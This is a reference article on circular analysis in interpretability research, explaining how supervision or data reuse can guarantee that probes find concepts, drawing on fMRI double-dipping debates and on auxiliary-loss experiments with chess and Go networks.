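# Circular analysis in interpretability: when training or labels guarantee that a probe finds a concept

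## Probes, supervision and two kinds of circularity

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its findings are that a model has a particular concept, such as falsehood in a language model or a horse in an image classifier. The usual evidence is a probe, a small second model that predicts the concept from the first model's internal numbers. Such a finding is circular when the analysis would have come out positive more or less regardless of the fact in dispute. This can happen when developers trained the network to output the concept, when the probe learned the concept from its own labels, or when researchers picked the best-looking result out of many.

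### What a probe measures

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Suppose a language model reads "Lyon is the capital of France". Its activations at layer 20 on the last word might form a vector **h** of 2,048 numbers. A researcher wants to know whether **h** encodes the concept "this sentence is false".

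To find out, a researcher collects a thousand short statements, labels each one true or false, records **h** for each and trains a linear probe. The probe computes **w**·**h** + b, where **w** is a vector of learned weights and b is a single learned number. A result above zero counts as "false" and a result below zero as "true". The probe thus divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and **w** is perpendicular to that boundary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general form ŷ = g(W**h** + b), which also covers concepts with many values, such as parts of speech. Training changes the probe but not the language model's weights.

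A probe should be judged by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples it did not train on, because activation vectors are so long that a probe can fit almost any labelling of a small sample. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on an image classifier, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. All 148 probes classified their training images perfectly, but their average accuracy on new images was 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

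How the network itself was trained matters just as much. Training tries to reduce a penalty called a loss, and most language models begin with a single one, for failing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can add an auxiliary loss, making the total L_main + λ·L_aux, where λ sets the weight of the added loss. In the running example, they might attach a small true/false classifier to layer 20 and adjust the whole network until the classifier succeeds. They can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, here statements paired with the answer "true" or "false". Both methods make falsehood a supervised concept, meaning that the network learns to produce the concept's labels or close stand-ins for them.

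A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without concept labels, to express **h** as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher then looks for a feature that activates on false statements, and still uses labels to choose and name it. If the language model itself was trained on true/false labels, its activations reflect that training whichever tool the researcher uses to analyze them.

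### Four readings of "the model has concept C"

The weakest reading is **decodability**, which means that some probe can predict C from the activations. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word "representation", has a matching bottom level. It includes any internal state that carries information about something, whether or not behaviour depends on it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. If the probe is unrestricted, decodability shows almost nothing about the model. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, which draws on a 2019 paper with Percy Liang, gives the example of training a network to label a camera's pictures, from which nobody concludes that the camera has learned image classification. Decodability is more informative when the probe is linear, because the concept then has to be available without much further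 computation.

**Emergence** is the claim that the network would have formed C even if training had not asked for it. Hewitt describes probing studies as starting from a broad hypothesis that a model "unsupervisedly developed a notion" of some linguistic property because the notion helps with its task. That is hard to test directly, so probing studies test a narrower hypothesis instead. They test whether a given family of probes, trained in a given way on given data, can predict the property from the activations on held-out examples better than some baseline. This narrower hypothesis does not address how the network acquired the property.

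The omission does little harm for models trained only to predict the next token. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two such models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They probed for each concept and also measured how strongly the gradient of the next-token loss (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) was concentrated in the directions the probes read, compared with random directions and with probes trained on arbitrary labels. This concentration first peaked before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. That is decent evidence that ordinary training was acting on those directions, although the timing alone does not prove that it created the concepts. Even in these models, the distinction between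 supervised and unsupervised concepts is not sharp, because five of the 12 "concepts" are word statistics, such as the probability of a word given the one before it, which a next-token loss comes close to rewarding directly.

A third reading concerns **use**: the model relies on C when it produces its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), following criteria from Harding (2023), reserves the word "representation" for activations that carry the information, that the model draws on for its task, and that could also get the matter wrong. One test of use deletes the probe's direction from the activations,

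**h̃** = **h** − (**h**·**w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**,

and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Results go both ways. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews work by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily hurt the model much. Belinkov also describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted activations with the help of a probe and made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects. More recently, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the internal features that produce a probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and found that they largely do not overlap with the features that drive the text the models generate. A null result from deletion needs care too, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

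Finally there is **meaning**: the direction **w** stands for C, and not for something that tends to accompany C. If the false statements in a dataset also have odd word pairings, a probe trained to detect falsehood could be detecting surprising text instead. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and gathered 50 horse-free images that it misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe with those images as the positive examples. On real test images, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy across the 148 concepts, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two directions were similar, with a mean cosine of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical. The researchers attribute much of the ordinary probes' accuracy to spurious correlations. Accuracy alone does not seem enough to establish meaning, but the result probably makes these correlations look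 somewhat more important than they are, because the researchers used the first probe to select the images, and the second therefore inherits part of what the first learned from real horses.

The distinction between whether a concept can be decoded and whether the model uses it is common in the probing literature. This reference adds emergence and meaning as separate claims. That grouping is its own, though each claim draws on the published work just cited.

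### Selection circularity and supervision circularity

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) defines a circular analysis as one that gives a model a test it will almost always pass, and then accepts the model because it passed. Rubinov divides such analyses into circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of knowledge. The sections below use a related division for probes, into selection circularity and supervision circularity. Both labels were coined for this reference.

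Selection circularity is the inflation of a result that comes from using the same dataset to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this practice double dipping. For example, a researcher might train one probe on each of a model's 32 layers, none of which carries any information about falsehood, and score all the probes on the same 100 statements. Each probe's expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the best of 32 independent scores would be about 60%. Neighbouring layers produce similar guesses, so a real search would inflate the best score by less. On 100 new statements, the winning probe's expected score is again 50%.

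In supervision circularity, by contrast, training or labels guarantee the finding, or nearly guarantee it. In the earlier example, developers attached a true/false classifier to layer 20. If that classifier is linear, it computes **u**·**h** + c for some weights **u** and offset c, and training has shaped the network so that this expression separates true statements from false ones. A researcher who then probes layer 20 searches over every possible **w** and b, including **w** = **u** and b = c, which is the classifier the developers built. So a probe exists that performs exactly as well as that classifier on both old and new statements, and with enough data the researcher will find it or a better one.

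Fine-tuning a network on true/false answers gives much the same guarantee that a probe will find the distinction in the final layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the intuition that a neural classifier must make its classes linearly separable in that layer, because the output is a simple readout of it. In earlier layers, separability is expected but not guaranteed. The probe's own labels can also make the analysis circular, since a flexible probe can learn from them a distinction that the network never made. Control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, measure how much this happens.

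A held-out test set exposes selection circularity but misses supervision circularity. In Belinkov's notation, a probe's score depends on the probe, the dataset used to train and test it, the original model, and the dataset that trained the original model. Fresh test statements replace part of the probing dataset and leave everything else unchanged. If accidents of one sample inflated the score, the inflation disappears when the sample is replaced. If the score results from the network's training, it persists, because every new statement passes through the same weights. The held-out accuracy is then genuine, and falsehood is decodable at layer 20, but the score doesn't show that falsehood would have been decodable if the network had been trained without the true/false labels. Testing that requires changing the original model's training dataset, by training a copy of the network in the same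 way without those labels (a label-removed model) and probing the copy.

Rubinov's circular analyses of knowledge are the nearest published precedent for this. In these analyses, researchers credit a new hypothesis with explaining something that known facts already explain, because they compared it only with a weak null model that left those facts out. For probes, the known fact is that developers trained the network on the labels, and an untrained copy of the network is a null model that leaves this fact out. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing trained networks with randomised ones, but they call this a very low bar and ask for tests against meaningful alternative hypotheses about the computation. For a supervised concept, the obvious alternative is that training on the labels produced it, which a comparison with an untrained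 network cannot test.

Circularity undermines the claim that a concept emerged without supervision, but supervised concepts can still be useful. Someone who wants a working falsehood detector only needs falsehood to be decodable, and it is. Supervision may also make the network more likely to use the concept. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) discuss networks that developers deliberately build around named concepts, and judge that the components assigned to those concepts are more likely to be causally relevant.

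### How much evidence supervision removes

Bayes' rule puts a size on the loss. The numbers here are an illustration and come from no experiment. Write E for the emergence claim and S for a successful probe on held-out data. Then

P(E | S) = P(S | E)·P(E) / [P(S | E)·P(E) + P(S | not E)·P(not E)].

A reader might start with a prior of 0.3 that a concept emerged. In the first case, nobody trained the network on the concept, and a probe succeeds with probability 0.9 if the concept emerged and 0.2 if it did not. The 0.2 allows for probes that succeed for poor reasons, such as picking up a correlate. A successful probe raises the probability of emergence from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66.

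Now suppose that the concept was a training target, which raises the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.98. The posterior is 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.686), or about 0.30, almost the same as the prior. The probe succeeds more often than before, but its success provides almost no evidence about emergence, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which has fallen from 4.5 to 1.01.

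Even if ten separately trained networks, all supervised on the concept, each gave a successful probe, and these were counted as independent evidence, the posterior would rise only to about 0.32. A failed probe would change it more, lowering it to about 0.18, but on these figures a probe would fail less than 2% of the time, and anyone who saw a failure would suspect a bug first. Rubinov has already connected circular analysis to a requirement from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, "bad evidence, no test", under which a claim gains no support from passing a test it was almost certain to pass. Applying this principle to concepts that developers trained into a network is this reference's own reasoning, as is the arithmetic above.

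Selection circularity affects the same probabilities. Searching many layers and reporting only the best one raises the 0.2, and using a fresh test set lowers it again. No test set will lower the 0.98, but using a model trained without the labels can, because training then no longer guarantees the probe's success.

Real experiments will often fall between the two cases. The labels may be loose stand-ins for the concept, or may have entered the network many layers away from the probe. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, for example, the posterior is about 0.40, so the probe still provides some evidence. The reasonable figures depend on what the training rewarded and where in the network it did so.

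## Double dipping in brain imaging and the reforms that followed

Neuroscientists encountered selection circularity on a large scale before interpretability researchers did, and debated it publicly for years. Most of the debate concerned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough proxy for nerve cell activity. The scanner divides the head into small boxes called voxels, typically 1 to 5 millimetres on a side, and records one number for each voxel every two or three seconds. A single image contains roughly 40,000 to 500,000 voxels.

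Researchers therefore often analyse a set of voxels together, called a region of interest. They may choose it by anatomy (all the voxels in the amygdala, say) or by function (all the voxels that respond more to words than to shapes). A comparison between two conditions, such as words and shapes, is called a contrast and written A − B. Researchers can average the region's activity, or they can try to decode from its pattern what the person was seeing or doing. A decoder is a classifier, like a probe in interpretability, but its inputs are voxel values instead of a network's activations.

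### Strong results from random numbers

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* supported its argument by applying widely accepted analyses to data that did not contain the effect being tested. One demonstration started from a real experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area on the underside of the brain, reflected the object's category, the judgement task, or both.

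They first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel in the area that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. Then they trained on the odd runs and tested on the even ones. For each pair of conditions, they assigned each test pattern to the condition with the more similar training pattern. Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task, compared with 50% for guessing. When they ran the same steps on random numbers, accuracy was about as high.

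The training and test runs were separate, but the even runs, which were used for testing, had also helped to choose the voxels. Among many voxels of pure noise, some will by chance differ between conditions in the same direction in both halves of the data, and selection based on all the runs is more likely to pick those voxels. When the researchers chose voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the circular analysis had given task and category decoding similar accuracy, but now task decoding fell to chance, while category decoding fell to about 75% and remained significant.

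The other demonstration is subtler because the region is real and the statistics that locate it are sound. The researchers simulated a volume of 30 × 30 × 20 voxels in which a central block of 100 voxels responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. They located the block with the contrast A − D, correcting for the number of voxels. Then they averaged over the region and tested A − B, for which the true difference was zero. A valid test at the 5% level should be significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but this test was significant in 20 of 100 at the 5% level and 9 of 100 at the 1% level.

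At the edge of the region, a borderline voxel tends to pass the threshold if noise raised its reading during A and to fail if noise lowered it. Noise therefore raises the selected voxels' average reading in A but not in B. Correcting for multiple comparisons limits the chance of finding a region where none exists, but noise still affects which voxels are included in the region.

To see how common such analyses were, the researchers read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 (15%) described their methods too briefly to judge. The 57 included papers whose main claims did not depend on the circular analysis, and the researchers did not think that all of them were wrong. They could not measure the size of the distortions from the published papers.

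### The proposed policy, and a shortcut that fails

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* recommends first avoiding selection where possible. Researchers can test every voxel, correct for the number of tests and report the whole map. If they want to look more closely at one region, they should show that their selection is independent of the later test when no true effect exists. A region defined by anatomy usually meets this condition, so they can use all their data to test it. If they can't show independence, they should choose the region using one part of the data and test it on another.

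Cross-validation wastes less data than a single split. Researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts, hold out each part in turn, fit on the other nine and combine the ten test results. They have to redo the voxel selection inside every fold. Choosing the voxels once on all ten parts and then cross-validating only the classifier repeats the mistake that produced 90% accuracy from random numbers. For fMRI, the policy recommends splitting by whole scanning runs, because readings taken close together in time resemble each other, and separating them would leave the training and test data dependent. As a last resort, researchers can publish a biased result that is visibly marked as biased.

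Some researchers thought that orthogonal contrasts let them skip all this. Suppose they select voxels by overall response, A + B, and then test the difference, A − B. The two contrast vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have a product of zero, so the selection seems to favour neither condition. But suppose there are n_A trials of A and n_B trials of B, each with independent noise of variance σ². The estimated responses Â and B̂ then have variances σ²/n_A and σ²/n_B, and

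Cov(Â + B̂, Â − B̂) = σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B.

This covariance is zero only if the two conditions have equal numbers of trials. With 40 trials of A and 10 of B, it is −0.075σ². Voxels then tend to pass the A + B filter when noise has raised B̂, the less precise estimate, so A − B is negative on average even if the conditions do not differ. The general condition for zero covariance under ordinary least squares is **c**_select^T (**X**^T**X**)⁻¹ **c**_test = 0, where **X** is the design matrix, which records what the person was doing at each time point. Even when this condition holds, a small bias can remain in fMRI because the noise is correlated from one moment to the next.

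Researchers can avoid this bias by selecting on the average of all trials pooled together. In the formula, Â then gets a weight proportional to n_A and B̂ a weight proportional to n_B, so the covariance is proportional to σ² − σ², which is zero. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, analyse a "flattened average" approach for recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity, where researchers often choose a time window after looking at the data. An interpretability researcher could produce the same bias by ranking neurons on the sum of their average activation over 400 true statements and their average over 100 false ones, and then testing the true–false difference on the same statements.

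### The quarrel over "voodoo" correlations

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) criticized a different kind of result, correlations between people's brain activity and their personality or feelings, in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. The paper's original title, "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", probably made the debate more hostile.

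Their suspicion started from a standard formula in psychological testing. Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation that researchers observe:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where reliability is the extent to which a measurement agrees with itself when repeated. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and that of voxel readings at about 0.7. Even a perfect true correlation would then appear as √0.56, or about 0.75 (they give 0.74). Yet one study had reported a correlation of 0.88 between people's distress at being socially rejected and activity in part of their frontal lobes, and another had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

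Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated correlations between brain activity and personality measures, and 53 replied with details. In 28 of the 53 cases, researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues showed in simulations that this procedure gives very high correlations from pure noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. They also applied it to 3,315 securities in New York, picking those whose prices moved opposite to the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, over ten trading days. The average correlation for those securities was −0.87.

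Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that this misdescribed the method. They argued that researchers make a single valid inference when they test every voxel, and that the correlation they report afterwards only describes the voxels that passed. Their simulation suggested that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations at typical sample sizes. They accepted that such correlations are biased upwards, but used the critics' survey to estimate the bias at about 0.12, which they considered modest.

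In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues pointed out that nobody now disputed that the correlations were inflated. They also quoted earlier papers to show that researchers had treated the correlations as more than descriptions. One, co-written by Lieberman, made a claim about effect size when it used such a correlation to conclude that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variance as a questionnaire (74% against 16%). The simulation by Lieberman and colleagues assumed 18 subjects, the average across the survey, but the studies that had reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12.

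The 0.12 figure is harder to defend because it comes from comparing circular correlations with independent ones from other studies. The independent ones are probably too high as well, since journals mostly publish significant results. Vul and colleagues argued that the inflation varies too unpredictably for any constant correction. In the only reanalysis they knew of, Poldrack and Mumford used cross-validation, which lowered a correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56 and the variance explained from 66% to 31%. One dataset can't establish a typical value, but it shows that the bias can be much larger than 0.12.

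Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. The arithmetic supports at least part of this explanation. With 18 subjects and a two-sided threshold of p < 0.001, a voxel passes only if its observed correlation exceeds about 0.71, however weak the true correlation is. With 100 subjects, the cutoff drops to about 0.32. Yarkoni's account seems to describe how severe the selection bias gets more than it offers a rival explanation, because the threshold inflates the estimate only when researchers compute it from the same data they used to select the voxels.

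The critics were right, then, about effect sizes. Some readers also took them to mean that most of the literature was noise, which they had not shown. Vul and colleagues rejected that interpretation and conceded that their all-noise simulations might have encouraged it. They said they had no statistical objection to using a properly corrected whole-brain analysis to find regions with nonzero correlations.

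### A dead salmon and a dispute over localisers

The best-known example from these years involves a related but separate mistake. Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon during a social perspective-taking task and found apparent brain activity. *Double dipping revisited* (Button, 2019), which reviews a decade of reform, presents the scan as a demonstration of poor control for multiple comparisons. If a researcher tests 100,000 voxels of pure noise at p < 0.001 without correction, about 100 will pass, even if the data are used only once. Double dipping makes the problem worse, because a researcher who then averages the same data over those 100 voxels will get a bar chart that appears to confirm the effect.

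The dead salmon study later gave its name to the "dead salmons" paper on AI interpretability by Méloux and colleagues. *The Failure of Blobology*, a much later essay on the misuse of fMRI, attributes the salmon result to imaging artifacts and complains that it misled the popular press. The essay also says, fairly, that statisticians had known about the selection problem for years, and *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* says much the same. The complaint about artifacts matters less, since the general lesson can be shown just as well with random numbers.

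Neuroimagers also disagreed about functional localisers. A localiser is a separate scan used only to find a brain region. A researcher might compare responses to faces and houses to locate the face-responsive area in each person's brain, then use other scans to test a new hypothesis about that area. This avoids double dipping, but in 2006 Friston and colleagues published a critique of localisers and Saxe and colleagues a defence. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* cites both papers and describes an advantage of each approach. Mapping the whole volume treats every location equally and needs no selection, while studying one region closely can reveal what the map misses.

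Vul and colleagues preferred to define regions separately in each person, because the same coordinates can fall on functionally different tissue in different brains. Button is more cautious, because a localiser is useful only if its task engages the same processes as the main experiment, and its results are noisy when there are few subjects. A test on a badly placed region is still unbiased, but it may measure tissue that the researchers didn't mean to study.

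### What the two sides could agree on

Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three other participants in the debate later wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), for which each answered fourteen questions before they drew up a list of answers they could all accept. They agreed that circularity was a real problem in neuroscience, that slight distortions were common and severe ones less so, and that a circular estimate is not a useful measure of effect size. They also agreed that nobody should base an inference on a circular analysis, and that researchers should keep exploring their data as long as they label the results as exploratory.

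They disagreed about whether to print circular estimates at all. Kriegeskorte and Vul would leave them out. Lindquist and Nichols, both statisticians, would allow them if they were clearly labeled and a valid test had detected the effect, and Poldrack generally wanted an unbiased estimate alongside them. Nichols also thought that circularity produced very few false positives and that uncorrected thresholds were a far more serious problem.

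Their discussion of independence is the most relevant part for neural networks. Nichols argued that only data from different people can be relied on to be independent, because two scans of one person share that person's peculiarities. Kriegeskorte and Vul replied that it depends on the claim. In the version they all signed, testing a claim about a population requires data from new people, while testing a claim about the people already in the study requires only new scanning runs from them. Nichols also objected that researchers have too little time and money for "double experiments" to be a requirement.

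### How far the reforms went

Small samples help to explain why the simplest remedy, splitting the data in half, did not catch on. Button reports that the average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants, and halving a sample of that size leaves little power to detect an effect. Most researchers kept their sample whole and tried to choose regions by an independent criterion. Shared data made this easier. For example, the online service Neurosynth pools the brain locations reported in published studies, so a researcher can choose a region without consulting the new data.

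Formal standards for reporting improved. In 2015–16 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping formed a committee on good practice, COBIDAS, which produced detailed guidelines on what an imaging paper should disclose. Button calls its checklist formidable, which reflects the many steps between the scanner and the published result. Some groups have gone further. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022) released all their laboratory's data on one brain response to visual symmetry, including 23 projects that were unpublished or under review. The published responses were stronger on average than the unpublished ones, at −1.14 against −0.80 microvolts. The researchers doubt that publication bias explains the gap, since the experiments differed in their images and tasks, but outsiders can now use the data to check.

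An independent criterion is not enough if the researcher chose it after seeing which one worked. Button therefore emphasises preregistration most, in which researchers register their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Uptake in fMRI research was poor. Between 2013 and March 2019, the Open Science Framework, a public registry, received more than 28,500 registrations, of which 102 related to fMRI. Journals published 26,068 fMRI articles over the same period, so there were about 0.4 registrations per 100 articles. Eye-tracking research had 328 registrations and 5,029 articles, or about 6.5 per 100. The comparison is crude, because other registries exist and a registration need not lead to exactly one article, but these problems are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap between two neighbouring fields.

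Button concluded that double dipping was still happening. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019), published the same year, lists it among errors that still appear in journals. In its example, researchers find no overall change in the activity of a population of neurons, then group the neurons by their initial activity. The least active neurons will tend to show an increase and the most active a decrease, even if nothing has changed, because extreme readings are partly noise.

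More recent papers show both old and new habits. *Sensitivity to Rule–Outcome Conflict in Social Decision Making* tests regions fixed in advance, reports a whole-brain search separately as exploratory, and corrects for multiple comparisons in both. *Prejudice Formation in Childhood* searches the whole brain for correlates of a social attitude at an uncorrected p < 0.01, requiring only that 20 neighbouring voxels pass that threshold together, though it warns that this raises the risk of false positives. These two examples don't show how common either habit is.

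### When the result replicates and is still circular

All of these reforms target noise. They would not catch Rubinov's circular analyses of knowledge, because the results of those analyses replicate. Rubinov's example is a photograph of a duck throwing back its head, which looks rather like a skvader, a mythical winged hare. Known duck behavior is enough to explain the photograph. Someone who leaves that knowledge out can find the resemblance striking, and taking another photograph of the duck will not correct the mistake.

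Rubinov calls the weak null model in such an analysis a strawman and proposes testing against a benchmark model that includes the known facts. The researcher generates many artificial datasets that match those facts but are otherwise as random as possible, computes the statistic of interest on each, and checks whether the value from the real data is unusual by comparison.

A worked example tests a proposed discovery in a toy brain network, a "controllable core" of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scores 3.02 on the relevant statistic. Random networks that keep each region's connectivity but not the network's clusters have a median score of 2.72 (95% interval 2.62 to 2.88), so the core looks like a discovery (p < 0.01). Random networks that also keep the clusters have a median of 3.00 (95% interval 2.87 to 3.12), and the core is no longer significant (p =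 0.36). Connectivity and clusters, which researchers already knew about, are enough to account for the core.

Rubinov judged that 56% of a sample of network-neuroscience studies from ten journals contained at least one analysis of this kind, and extrapolated to more than 3,000 studies over a decade, though he describes the extrapolation as rough. The 56% figure is less certain than the 42% for double dipping, because deciding which facts a null model should have included takes more judgement than checking whether someone used the same data twice. The remedy also requires a benchmark model of what is already known in a field, and on Rubinov's own account, research on vision has none.

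### From brains to neural networks

Much of the statistical advice also applies to interpretability, where it is far easier to follow. A researcher can write or generate another thousand statements and record a model's activations on them without recruiting anyone, so Nichols's objection to double experiments mostly doesn't apply. Repeating the choice of layer inside every cross-validation fold usually requires only more computing. The researcher can also read every activation directly instead of inferring activity from blood flow, and the same input gives the same activations each time, apart from small numerical differences.

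This reliability does remove a useful warning sign. Vul and colleagues grew suspicious because noisy instruments limit the correlations that anyone could honestly observe. Activations have no comparable limit, so a probe's 99% accuracy may be genuine, and a high score gives no one a reason to ask how the researchers got it.

Fresh data are also cheap for only some claims. In the terms that Kriegeskorte and colleagues agreed on, a trained network is like a person and a new batch of statements is like another scanning run. New statements can support a claim about that network, but a claim about what a kind of training generally produces needs several separately trained networks. For the largest language models, training those networks costs far more than scanning another 19 volunteers.

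Full access to a system also does not guarantee understanding of it. Rubinov cites a study in which popular neuroscience methods, applied to ideal data from a computer chip, failed to explain how the chip worked.

The biggest difference from brain imaging is that developers can train a neural network to represent a named concept by adding an auxiliary loss for it. In the object-viewing experiment, nobody had first adjusted the volunteers' neurons until a classifier could read "animate" from them. Neither correcting for multiple tests nor preregistering the analysis removes the supervision circularity that this training creates. However, interpretability researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can train the network again without the labels.

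## Auxiliary losses and layers trained to output named concepts

With an auxiliary loss, developers build a probe into the network and train the network so that the probe can predict a concept's labels. A researcher who later probes the same layer for that concept will almost certainly find it. The guarantee covers only that layer and those labels. It does not establish whether the rest of the network uses the concept or whether the labels capture what their names suggest.

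### A trained head is already a probe

Suppose, as in the earlier true/false example, that developers attach a linear head to some layer (a small output module that computes **u**·**h** + c) and train the network on the main loss plus the auxiliary one, L_task + λ·L_aux. Once training is over, let R(**w**, b) be the average loss of the readout **w**·**h** + b on some dataset. The head itself scores R(**u**, c). A linear probe can use any **w** and b, including **u** and c, so

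min R(**w**, b) ≤ R(**u**, c).

The best linear probe therefore does at least as well as the head when both are measured by the same loss on the same data. The same is true of accuracy, so if the head is right 95% of the time, some linear probe is right at least 95% of the time. A probe trained in practice can fall slightly short because the researcher has to find **w** from a limited sample.

The weight λ affects the guarantee only through how well the head learned, because it does not appear in the inequality. If λ was so small that the head reached only 55% accuracy, the guarantee is 55%, and a probe that scored 95% would need another explanation. If the head is not linear, the guarantee applies to probes with the same architecture as the head, and to linear probes on the head's last hidden layer.

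Researchers often probe for a concept K that is only related to the labels. In the board game Go, for example, a network might learn to predict who will own each point when the game ends. A point occupied by a dead stone (one that its owner can't save) nearly always goes to the opponent, so a network trained on ownership will also reveal which stones are dead. Suppose the head matches its label with probability a, and the label matches K with probability r. The head can disagree with K only if at least one of those matches fails, which happens with probability at most (1 − a) + (1 − r). So a probe can read K with accuracy of at least

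1 − (1 − a) − (1 − r) = a + r − 1.

With a = 0.95 and r = 0.90, this gives 0.85. For a yes/no concept the true figure may be higher, because two errors on the same example cancel out. It would be 0.86 if the errors were independent and 0.95 if they overlapped as much as possible.

The bound weakens quickly as a and r fall. When both are 0.75, it guarantees only 50%, which is no better than random guessing on a yes/no concept. The bound also needs to be compared with the base rate, since if K holds in 85% of examples, a probe that always answers "yes" is right 85% of the time.

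### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee does not cover earlier layers. The network computes **h** from them, so they already contain the information in some form, but it may be spread over several words of the input or arranged so that no linear probe can read it. The figures a and r also apply only to the data used to measure them. A falsehood head that classifies 95% of encyclopedia sentences correctly may do much worse on sarcastic forum posts, and any probe that relies on the same activations may too.

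The guarantee can also hold for more than one direction. If some vector **v** gives the same value of **v**·**h** for every example, the readouts **w** and **w** + **v** make identical predictions once b is adjusted, though they may point in quite different directions. A researcher who finds a working direction therefore can't assume it is the one the developers' head uses.

Most importantly, the main task may not use the concept, because L_task has its own output head, which might give **u** no weight. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested this with chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*.

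The researchers trained 24 language models of 86 million parameters each on lists of chess moves. Half the models had an extra linear head on the final layer, trained to predict what stood on each of the 64 squares. The other 12 served as label-removed models, with the same data and main objectives but no extra head. After training these 12, the researchers froze each network and trained an ordinary linear probe on its final layer.

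Empty squares are easy to guess, so the informative score counts only squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one. For models trained to predict the next token on 500,000 random games, the extra head raised this score from 60% to 95%. For models trained on 16 million human games, the head raised it from 92% to over 99.9%. Probing only the jointly trained models would therefore lead someone to greatly overestimate how much information about the board next-token training alone produces in the random-game model, and to modestly overestimate it in the human-game model.

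The more accurate board representation had almost no effect on how well the model followed the rules. On the small random dataset, 96.3% of the ordinary model's moves were legal, compared with 96.1% for the model with the extra head. The researchers also built an adversary that chose its own legal moves to push the model into making an illegal one. Against next-token models trained on random games, it succeeded at least 97% of the time, with or without the head.

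Another attack aimed to make the board readout as wrong as possible. Only about 2% of the resulting illegal moves by the next-token model trained on human games with the extra head would have been legal on the board the head reported. The readout was accurate enough to rule out the rest.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the two losses at the final layer, found them almost perpendicular, and concluded that the two heads rely on independent parts of the activations. But in a space of 768 dimensions, two arbitrary directions are usually close to perpendicular. The comparison also covers only the layer just before the output, so it gives little evidence about whether earlier layers use a board to work out the legal moves. The lack of any improvement in play is stronger evidence.

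### What the losses of game-playing networks rewarded

Researchers have made claims about internal concepts in several game-playing networks. Three well-known ones were trained with different losses, and these differences affect whether a concept in the network counts as emergent.

| Network | Predictions its loss rewarded | Status of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | Good moves, the winner, the opponent's reply, the final score, the owner of each point | Territory and score are supervised |
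| AlphaZero (chess) | Good moves and the result | King safety and mobility have no labels; overall evaluation is close to a target |
| Othello-GPT (Othello) | The next move | The board has no labels, but it determines which moves are legal |

KataGo is a program that learns by playing against itself. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its ownership loss as

−w_o Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p),

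summed over board points l and players p. Here o records who finally owned the point, ô is the network's prediction, and w_o is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board. The ownership head is a linear readout of the layer just before it, followed by a function that squashes the result between −1 and 1. The derivation above therefore applies almost exactly, and finding territory in that layer with a linear probe would say next to nothing about emergence.

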